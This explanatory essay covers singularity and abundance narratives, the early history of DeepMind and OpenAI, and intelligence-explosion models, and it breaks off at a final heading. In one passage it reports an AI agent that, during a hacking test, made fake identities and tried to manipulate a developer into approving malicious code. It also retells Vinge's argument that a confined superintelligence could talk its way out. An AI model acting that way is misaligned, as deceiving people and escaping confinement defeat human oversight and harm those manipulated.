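# Abundance and Singularity Narratives in the AI Industry and Their Place in Debates about AI Risk

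## What "abundance" and "the singularity" mean in AI

Many of the people who build and fund advanced artificial intelligence (AI) justify the work with two ideas, abundance and the singularity. Abundance, in their writing, means that AI makes intelligence, goods and services so cheap that material scarcity largely ends. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. Both ideas are decades older than the companies that now use them. The people who promise these futures often warn of dangers too.

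Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, used both terms in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). He wrote that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and that the coming change would be perhaps ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, though he gave no calculation. He thought that resources might stop limiting human progress, which would open "an amazing new era of abundance". He also complained that progress was "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and blamed a commercial and geopolitical race. He wanted the United States to set up a body to test the most capable models before release. That body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

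### The singularity

The idea of the singularity rests on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument also assumes that each improvement is not much harder than the one before. If it were, progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

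*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good's argument and popularized the name "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, whether through AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with animals that the aftermath was unforeseeable. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave humans roughly where animals are now. Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our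 models must be discarded and a new ...".

Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome of the singularity. He doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. Anyone who accepts that argument will expect national regulation, or a pause by one company, to fail. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict AI's future, points out that this argument was absent from Vinge's first statement of the idea in 1983. It also shows that similar predictions are older than computers. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

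Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later joined Google, argued that the singularity follows from a law of history. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) generalizes from microchips, whose power had doubled at regular intervals for decades. Kurzweil conceded that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. But he argued that each new technology takes over with a steeper curve than the last, and that the curves together add up to steady exponential growth. He called this the law of accelerating returns, extended it back to the Big Bang, and predicted that the singularity, which he saw as a merger of human and machine intelligence, would come in the mid-2040s. Vinge had been uneasy about the singularity, but Kurzweil called it our "destiny". People who think the singularity is likely, and who want to bring it about or at least steer it, are called singularitarians.

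The problem with Kurzweil's law is that an S-curve looks like an exponential for a long time. The standard S-curve, L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), rises towards a ceiling L, but while the time t is far below the midpoint t₀, it almost equals L·e^(k(t − t₀)), which has no ceiling. Nobody can distinguish the two curves using only data from before the bend. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis's own forecasts have sometimes been wrong too. He once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising.

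By 2026 people in the industry were describing the singularity as already under way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected examples that summer. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, preferred "the AI exponential". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in which he said that the singularity had begun (*Import AI 477*, 2026).

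They do not all mean what Vinge meant by the singularity. He considered superhuman intelligence its essence. Clark describes a time when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace, and he has good evidence for this. AI systems have supplied core insights that helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Vinge's version requires more than faster science. Axios noted in August that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

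### Abundance

The hope that machines will end scarcity is much older than AI. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might work fifteen hours a week. Living standards have risen roughly as he predicted, but working hours have not fallen to fifteen a week. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), the political writer Murray Bookchin argued that the technology for plenty already existed and that social hierarchy stood in the way. His objection applies to every later version of the promise, because producing enough for everyone and distributing it to everyone are separate problems.

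Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler brought the idea to Silicon Valley in its current form with *Abundance* (2012). Diamandis, who founded the X Prize Foundation, had already set up Singularity University with Kurzweil, so the two ideas were linked well before the present AI boom. The book opens with aluminium, which is common in the Earth's crust but was a luxury in the mid-nineteenth century because chemists could hardly separate it from its ore. Electrolysis then made it cheap. Diamandis and Kotler generalise from this example, arguing that what people call scarcity is often a lack of access, and that technology opens access. They expected fast-improving technologies, including AI, to bring clean water, food, energy, schooling and medical care, which they described as the basics of a decent life, within everyone's reach in about a generation.

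AI companies have since reduced the list of causes to one and lengthened the list of effects. They argue roughly that intelligence goes into making everything, so if AI makes intelligence cheap, it will yield new medicines, energy sources and materials, and goods in general will get cheap too. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, foresees "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", but concedes that this outcome "is not guaranteed" and then discusses who will hold power. Hassabis writes of a "post-scarcity world" that would need new economic models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reports that he foresees a shakeout of 10 or 15 years first. However, cheap discoveries do not make city land cheap or clinical trials quick, and the argument leaves open who owns the machines.

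Abundance does not require a singularity either. Vinge described a future in which computer hardware performance levels off and machines never surpass human intelligence. He thought people would probably see it as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A singularity could happen without abundance if it ended in human extinction. Company leaders who write as though a singularity naturally leads to abundance are adding the claim that the machines will stay under control and work for people in general.

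"Abundance" also refers to supply-side abundance, a US political programme that Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson popularised in their own book called *Abundance* (2025). Its supporters want to build more housing, energy and infrastructure by removing legal obstacles in zoning, permitting and procurement. Their plans do not depend on forecasts about machine intelligence.

### AGI, superintelligence and what could go wrong

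Most of these forecasts depend on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which writers define differently. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Fisher and Severini define it as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, which is a much easier standard to meet.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Vinge distinguished thinking faster from thinking better, and suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years might still never reach a human insight. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Tim Genewein lists four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, a new technical paradigm, recursive self-improvement, and better coordination among many AI agents.

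There is no agreed scale for any of this, which matters now that companies propose limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. OpenAI did not say what the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories kept to it.

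An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens. AI could create an existential risk through misuse, such as someone using it to make a biological weapon, or through misalignment. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its makers and users did not intend. In August 2026, according to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed behavior of this kind by an Anthropic agent. During an unusually permissive test of its hacking abilities, the agent had created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted.

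The existential worry is that a system nobody can outthink might behave similarly. In 1993, Vinge explained why he did not trust confinement as a remedy. He imagined a person locked in a house who could communicate only through a narrow channel with jailers who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

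### How a promised future acts on the present

Forecasts about a technology can influence its development, because the people who hear them decide whether to fund it, work on it or permit it. The sociology of expectations studies this effect; *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes its subject as the informal production and circulation of expectations in science and technology. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, hold that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its practical value is unproven but investors must keep funding it.

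Harro van Lente, who co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), described in the 1990s how promises about a technology become requirements. A researcher promises that a technology will do something valuable. Funders and firms put the promise on their agendas and set aside money and people for it. The researchers then have to deliver, and competitors have to join in or explain why they have not. Moore's law is the usual example. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers came to use the observation as a schedule, and each planned to meet it because it expected the others to, which helped make the forecast come true.

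Rehak (2025) recalls in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal that also asked for money. The sums are now larger. Axios reported in August 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several top researchers to start a firm with a similar aim, backed by Google. The investors funded these companies, and the researchers moved, because they expected a closed loop of self-improvement, though none of the investors had seen one.

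Expectations about AI also affect what legislators permit, though this is harder to trace than their effect on funding. A legislator who expects AI to cure cancer has a reason not to regulate it, and one who expects it to kill everyone has a reason to do so, so warnings work as expectations too. Fisher and Severini give a clear example. In May 2023 a large group of AI experts signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that warned of human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded with proposals for steps towards global governance of AI. Such a warning also implies to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

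Brown describes biotechnology as a field that swings between hype and disappointment. Promises can attract money and talent, which raise the odds of success, but they can't change the underlying chemistry.

In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology policy, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, publicly performed and institutionally backed picture of a desirable future that technology will help to bring about. They had compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Americans tended to picture a dangerous force that a responsible government must contain, while South Koreans pictured an engine of national development, and the two states made different policies for the same technology. A laboratory's own expectation becomes an imaginary only when a public shares it and institutions plan around it.

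Abundance through AI may be turning into one. Google DeepMind now runs an institute that publishes essays on the world after AGI. One of them, *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that society also needs visions of utopia. Stephen Cave is a Cambridge academic, and the utopianism he recommends is humble. Still, the company is paying for the discussion of what a better world should look like while selling the product that is supposed to deliver it.

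### False, insincere or reckless

Critics often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: these promises are false, the people who make them do not believe them, and the promises lead people to accept too much risk.

Whether the promise is false is an empirical question. Fisher and Severini argue that the deepest disagreements, such as whether innovation will keep accelerating or stagnate, are not open to scientific proof. That seems right for the distant future but too strong for the near term, because many of the promises have dates or measurable parts. Good's forecast expired in 2000, and Vinge's runs until 2030. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Clark accepts that ideas have been getting harder to find but says that AI has begun to change this. He is wrong if output per researcher keeps falling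 while AI spreads through laboratories. For abundance, the relevant figures are prices, incomes and health, and they must include people who own no AI shares.

Outsiders can only infer whether someone is insincere, because that depends on what he believes. What a founder said in private, or before he had anything to sell, is better evidence than what he tells investors, and so is conduct that puts him at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that its September 2026 pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. That is better evidence than a line in an essay, although the claim of a competitive disadvantage is the company's own. Rehak suggests that talk of AGI might be related to the speakers' business motives. It might, but a financial motive alone proves little about sincerity, since people also go into business because of what they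 believe. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treat AGI as "a marketing ploy" while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it "as an entirely serious goal".

People can sincerely believe something that also serves their interests. They may be rationalising without knowing it, that is, giving a respectable reason for something they would have done anyway for other reasons. The best test is a situation in which the promise conflicts with the speaker's interests. A speaker is probably rationalising if he concludes that the promise justifies speed when speed is profitable and regulation when regulation would hurt his rivals. He probably is not if he gives up revenue or a lead because he thinks his own account of the future requires it.

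To show that a promise makes people reckless, a critic has to find decisions for which companies cited the promised benefits as the reason, such as skipping a safety test, fighting a law, or accepting a danger on behalf of people who had no vote. Ideally, the critic would also compare these with the decisions of people in the same position who did not believe the promise, but this is rarely possible. Fisher and Severini describe a plausible mechanism in which belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. The belief does not determine the response, though, since Hassabis holds it about as firmly as anyone and wants a body that could slow the industry down.

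A true and sincere promise of abundance may be the most dangerous kind, because a larger benefit seems to justify a larger risk. A critic who thinks AGI is a fantasy cannot also say, without further argument, that pursuing it may kill everyone. That critic can still say that the pursuit wastes money, concentrates power and puts unreliable systems in charge of important things, but those are different risks that call for different rules.

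## How believers in the singularity came to found AI companies

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed in superintelligence years before anyone could sell anything close to it. Several of them had read, met or received help from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher and writer. Yudkowsky at first wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, but he has since spent more than twenty years warning that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

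### Yudkowsky's plan to hurry

As a teenager in the mid-1990s, Yudkowsky read a sentence in a library book by Vinge about history reaching a place where "extrapolation breaks down". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he recalled knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading Vinge, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in *Sites*, a 1996 mailing-list post, and offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

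Yudkowsky had an argument for this, which he later criticized in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every action is worth the same, so people can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do and may as well act as though life has a meaning. They have argued for millennia about what the meaning is without settling it, so they need a superintelligence to find out. If the superintelligence killed everyone, then either that was right, or nothing was right and nobody had grounds to object. Yudkowsky later found many mistakes in this argument. The worst was probably the assumption that any mind intelligent enough to work out what is right would feel obliged to do it.

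In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) he defined a singularitarian as someone who works to create greater-than-human intelligence, whereas an earlier definition had required only advocacy of the idea. By then he also had more practical reasons for wanting it created quickly. He thought that somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence should come first because it could at least have a conscience. The weapon he feared most was nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules. He also thought that delay would condemn living people, including his four grandparents, to die of old age, and that bans would drive the work into secret programmes run by rogue states or terrorists. He favoured speed even though he saw that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up "into spare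 atoms".

*The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out how Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to bring about the singularity. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence gained each time to make further improvements. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He planned to raise money from "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley". AI would first be put to use as a programming tool, since he considered source code its natural domain. He wanted supporters to fight any attempt by governments to regulate AI development, and to evade the rules if they passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit organisation he had proposed to carry out the plan, was founded in July 2000.

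He missed the dates by a wide margin. But he was right about programming, and about where the money would come from.

### Why he changed his mind

Around 2000, Yudkowsky began to work on how to give an AI a morality, which he called Friendly AI. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he says he first treated this work as a contingency plan, in case his argument about the meaning of life turned out to be wrong. By then he had dropped the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but his strategy barely changed. He still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had the money, and he kept repeating his old arguments against government control.

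A technical idea decisively changed Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of AI. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he was trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thinking. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, which also produce unlikely results, and arrived at the general notion of an optimization process, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Such a process needs a model linking actions to outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes, but nothing about it favours a humane scoring function over any other. When he looked back at his 1997 AI design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

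Yudkowsky dates this to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), and says he then decided to stop. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) puts the last step in 2003. He wrote the essays about six years after the events, and admits in them that he is unsure of the order and could not bear to reread his old work. The main outline still holds up, because his April 2001 revision of the *Principles* combines Friendly AI with the original call for speed, as he describes.

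The main thing he gave up in 2002 was an argument he had both heard and made himself, that if a careful project slowed down to work on safety, careless ones would overtake it. He came to think that the safety of the AI mattered, rather than how a project compared with its rivals, because even the best available project could kill everyone. He concluded that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe. But in 2008 he still thought the usual complaints about regulation were more or less correct.

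The reversal had a drawback, because according to Yudkowsky, people in the field lose status as soon as they admit they aren't ready to write code. The reversal also changed the institute's work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

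### From the summits to DeepMind

The institute kept the word "singularity" in its name for another decade and became a meeting place for people who took the idea seriously. Between 2004 and 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and the investor Peter Thiel became a donor. It also started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that ran from 2006 to 2012. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the August 2010 summit while they were setting up DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman.

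Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported in *Ego, fear and money*, for *The New York Times*, that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to catch Thiel's interest by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm then invested £1.4 million in DeepMind, and Thiel became its first major investor. Yudkowsky helped even though he had by then opposed rushing AI development for eight years, probably because DeepMind's founders shared his fears. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world.

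The founders' statements from those years are good evidence of their beliefs, because they had no product and few people in business wanted to hear about AGI. Legg talked openly about the dangers in a 2011 interview with the website Less Wrong, which NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls revealing. He ranked AI as the top risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. At the end of that year he gave 2025 as the most likely date for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his forecast. He is unlikely to have invented the danger to impress investors, because those dates were well beyond the life of a venture fund.

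Fear of AI also led some people to invest in it. Around 2012 Musk told Hassabis that he meant to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who worried about the same danger, invested in later rounds, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

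Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology safe. Then large companies began to bid for researchers. Late in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto auctioned themselves to Google for $44 million, after DeepMind had dropped out early. Hassabis decided that he had to sell. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout, but Mark Zuckerberg would not accept their conditions that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. The founders sold to Google for $650 million. They seem to have meant what they said about safety, since they passed up money for it. But within about three years of starting, they gave up independence, the safeguard they thought best, because competitors could pay more.

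### OpenAI as an answer to DeepMind

The usual story of OpenAI's founding starts with an argument between Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that people would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. According to Metz and colleagues, a dinner between Musk and Sam Altman a few weeks later led to OpenAI.

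Altman had already proposed the laboratory in May, so the quarrel can't have been the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message he sent Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The website Tom's Hardware reported that Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation".

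The second part of Altman's message does not follow from the first. Vinge had argued in 1993 that nobody could prevent the singularity. But even if AI is coming anyway, a person who fears it could work on safety for whoever builds it, press for rules, or do nothing. Starting another laboratory makes sense only if it matters who builds AI first and the newcomer would be a safer winner than Google. Altman and Musk believed both. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

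By June 2015 Sam Altman and Elon Musk had the outline of a plan. In an email listed by Tech Emails, Altman described the mission as being to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He was promising shared benefit years before OpenAI had anything to sell. In Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he also suggests holding back a letter on AI regulation until the laboratory was under way, then presenting it as the thoughts of people who were now building the technology. Musk replied "Agree on all". A call for rules might well carry more weight coming from a builder, and Altman expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Waiting also suited the two men because they could enter the field before asking anyone to restrict it. The email fits either motive, and Altman may well have had both.

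OpenAI's founders did not trust each other for long. Late in 2017 Musk tried to take control of the company and merge it with Tesla. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded him of his fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship" and argued against a structure that would let Musk become the dictator. Musk left in February 2018. Three years later Dario Amodei, who had discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, left OpenAI with colleagues and founded Anthropic, because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Fear of DeepMind had helped lead to OpenAI's founding, so both groups responded to distrust of an existing AI company by starting their own.

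This is far from the singularitarians' own rules. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky required them to count anyone's success as their own, and he did not accept anyone as a singularitarian who counted only their own AI as a success.

### Did Yudkowsky speed up AGI?

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside mainstream opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted the post and interpreted it as a reply to Yudkowsky's attacks on Altman and his peers, which is a reason to discount the claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else.

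Altman's claim about DeepMind is true, at least as far as the introduction to Thiel goes. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check, though he was there and ought to know. In the May 2015 email, he worries about Google and does not mention Yudkowsky. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* notes that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed many of the same arguments as Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may therefore have influenced OpenAI indirectly.

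The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is surely wrong. Hinton and his students showed in 2012 that neural networks could recognise objects far better than people in the field expected, and Baidu, Google and Microsoft bid tens of millions of dollars for them. Those companies had reason to want better image recognition without believing in the singularity. Without Yudkowsky there would still have been a large AI industry, though it might have taken longer to adopt AGI as an explicit goal and might have had fewer people working on safety. Critics give these ideas an even larger role. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres include singularitarianism among the seven movements they call TESCREAL and hold responsible for the pursuit of AGI.

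### The intelligence explosion as an equation

All of these people took some version of Good's intelligence explosion seriously. Such an explosion depends on AI getting better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

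A simple equation captures the question:

dI/dt = c·I^a

Here I is the intelligence of the best AI, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, c is a constant that sets the pace, and a measures the returns. If a is 1, an AI twice as intelligent improves twice as fast in absolute terms. If a is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if a is ½, about 1.4 times as fast. The table starts each case at I = 1 with c = 1 per year, so all three start out improving at the same rate.

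| a | Solution | Time to double | Time to reach 4 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | I = (1 + t/2)² | 9.9 months | 2 years | 61 years |
| 1 | I = e^t | 8.3 months | 16.6 months | 6.9 years |
| 2 | I = 1/(1 − t) | 6 months | 9 months | about 9 hours short of 1 year |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − a) times as long as the one before. At a = 1, every doubling takes 8.3 months, so growth is exponential. At a = ½, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last, so growth continues but keeps slowing in percentage terms. At a = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the first takes six months, the second three, and the third one and a half. Infinitely many doublings then fit into exactly one year, and I goes to infinity at the end of it. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it happens for any a above 1. I goes to infinity at time 1/((a − 1)c), which would be ten years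 for a = 1.1.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so an equation that blows up must stop being true at some point before it does. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives an example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

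Bostrom derived the case a = 2 differently. He took an AI's rate of improvement to be the design effort going into it (optimization power) divided by the effort that one more unit of improvement requires (recalcitrance). If the AI does the design work, optimization power rises in proportion to I. Then a is 1 if recalcitrance is constant, and 2 if recalcitrance falls as 1/I because a smarter system is easier to improve. In Bostrom's example, intelligence goes to infinity in 18 months.

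### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI might reach human-level intelligence but disputes the assumption that intelligence would keep growing rapidly through several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he found the evidence thin. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the singularity hypothesis, had argued that small differences in design ability produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

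Thorstad's main reason for expecting *a* to be low is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved for each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by raising its research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

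He wrongly uses the eighteenfold figure against Bostrom, who had cited Moore's law as evidence of falling recalcitrance. The figure is the increase in effort per doubling, but recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they rose about three-million-fold, so the last doubling added roughly 1.5 million times as many transistors as the first. Since that doubling took eighteen times the effort, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 80,000. In the equation, these figures give an a of about 0.8 for a research staff of fixed size. If the chips did the research, and twice the transistors meant twice the research, a would be about 1.8. Growth can therefore still be explosive when ideas get much harder to find, as long as the supply of research effort grows fast enough.

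But Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that doubling the transistors does not double the research. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If research ability responds as weakly to computing power, *a* falls well below 1.

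The chess and Go results depend on the scale, however. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time. Its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. No one has found a natural unit of intelligence, and the value of *a* changes with the unit. Arguments from historical curves therefore can't settle the matter in either direction, which is a problem for Bostrom at least as much as for Thorstad. Yudkowsky has said that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

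Another objection is that bottlenecks would limit any acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. AI research needs chips, and chips need factories, mines and power stations, which nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. Thorstad adds that transistors are approaching the size of atoms and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. The reply is that the limit rises as the bottleneck shrinks. If only a hundredth of the work were left to people, research could run up to a hundred times faster. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade's research into a year, which would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense but would be hard for governments to keep up with.

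### AI research by AI in 2026

For most of this debate, nobody had seen an AI do serious AI research. By 2026, companies were reporting that their AIs did, though people were still in charge. Jack Clark reported that Anthropic was producing almost ten times as much code per researcher as in its first four years. This is the sort of evidence that Thorstad asked for and Good never had. It supports the first step of the argument, that machines can do part of the work of designing machines.

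It shows less about a. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. If coding takes up nine-tenths of the time, the research goes 5.3 times faster. More code also may not mean more progress. And the companies were buying far more chips over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of any acceleration came from AI improving AI. The best evidence would be a laboratory whose models improved faster and faster while its chips and staff stayed the same, but no laboratory has published such a result.

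The mathematical results count against one of Thorstad's points. He may be right that every field runs out of easy ideas, but AI systems have now helped to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A new kind of researcher can evidently find ideas that human researchers could not, and there may be considerably more ideas within reach than human progress suggested. No one knows how long that will last. As of August 2026, people still chose the research goals and checked the results, and those tasks are the obvious candidates for Thorstad's bottleneck.

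### One belief, two conclusions

The value of *a* matters for the race between laboratories as well as for the forecast. If two laboratories follow the equation, one three months behind the other, and *a* = 2, the follower is at 4 when the leader reaches 1,000. With *a* = 1 the follower is at about 780, and with *a* = ½ it is at about 990. Musk's fear that whoever won would rule the world makes sense if *a* = 2, but very little sense if *a* = ½. If Thorstad is right about growth, he has weakened the case for starting OpenAI as well as the case for fearing a sudden takeover by a machine. He notes that when superintelligence comes slowly, other projects have time to compete and everyone has time to react. AI could still do great harm at a slower pace, but people who argue that it will need to explain how it would.

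The companies and the warnings therefore came from the same belief, and often from the same people. Legg called AI the century's greatest risk while he was building it. Both the warnings and the promises came before the money, so it is hard to dismiss the early warnings as marketing or the early promises as a cover for greed. The founders may still have been rationalising. All of them concluded that their fears required them to do the most exciting work available, and DeepMind's founders gave up independence when it became expensive. Yudkowsky believed in the intelligence explosion as firmly as any of them, but after 2002 he parted from them over whether being careful and first is enough to make a builder safe.

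## The argument that delaying AI costs lives

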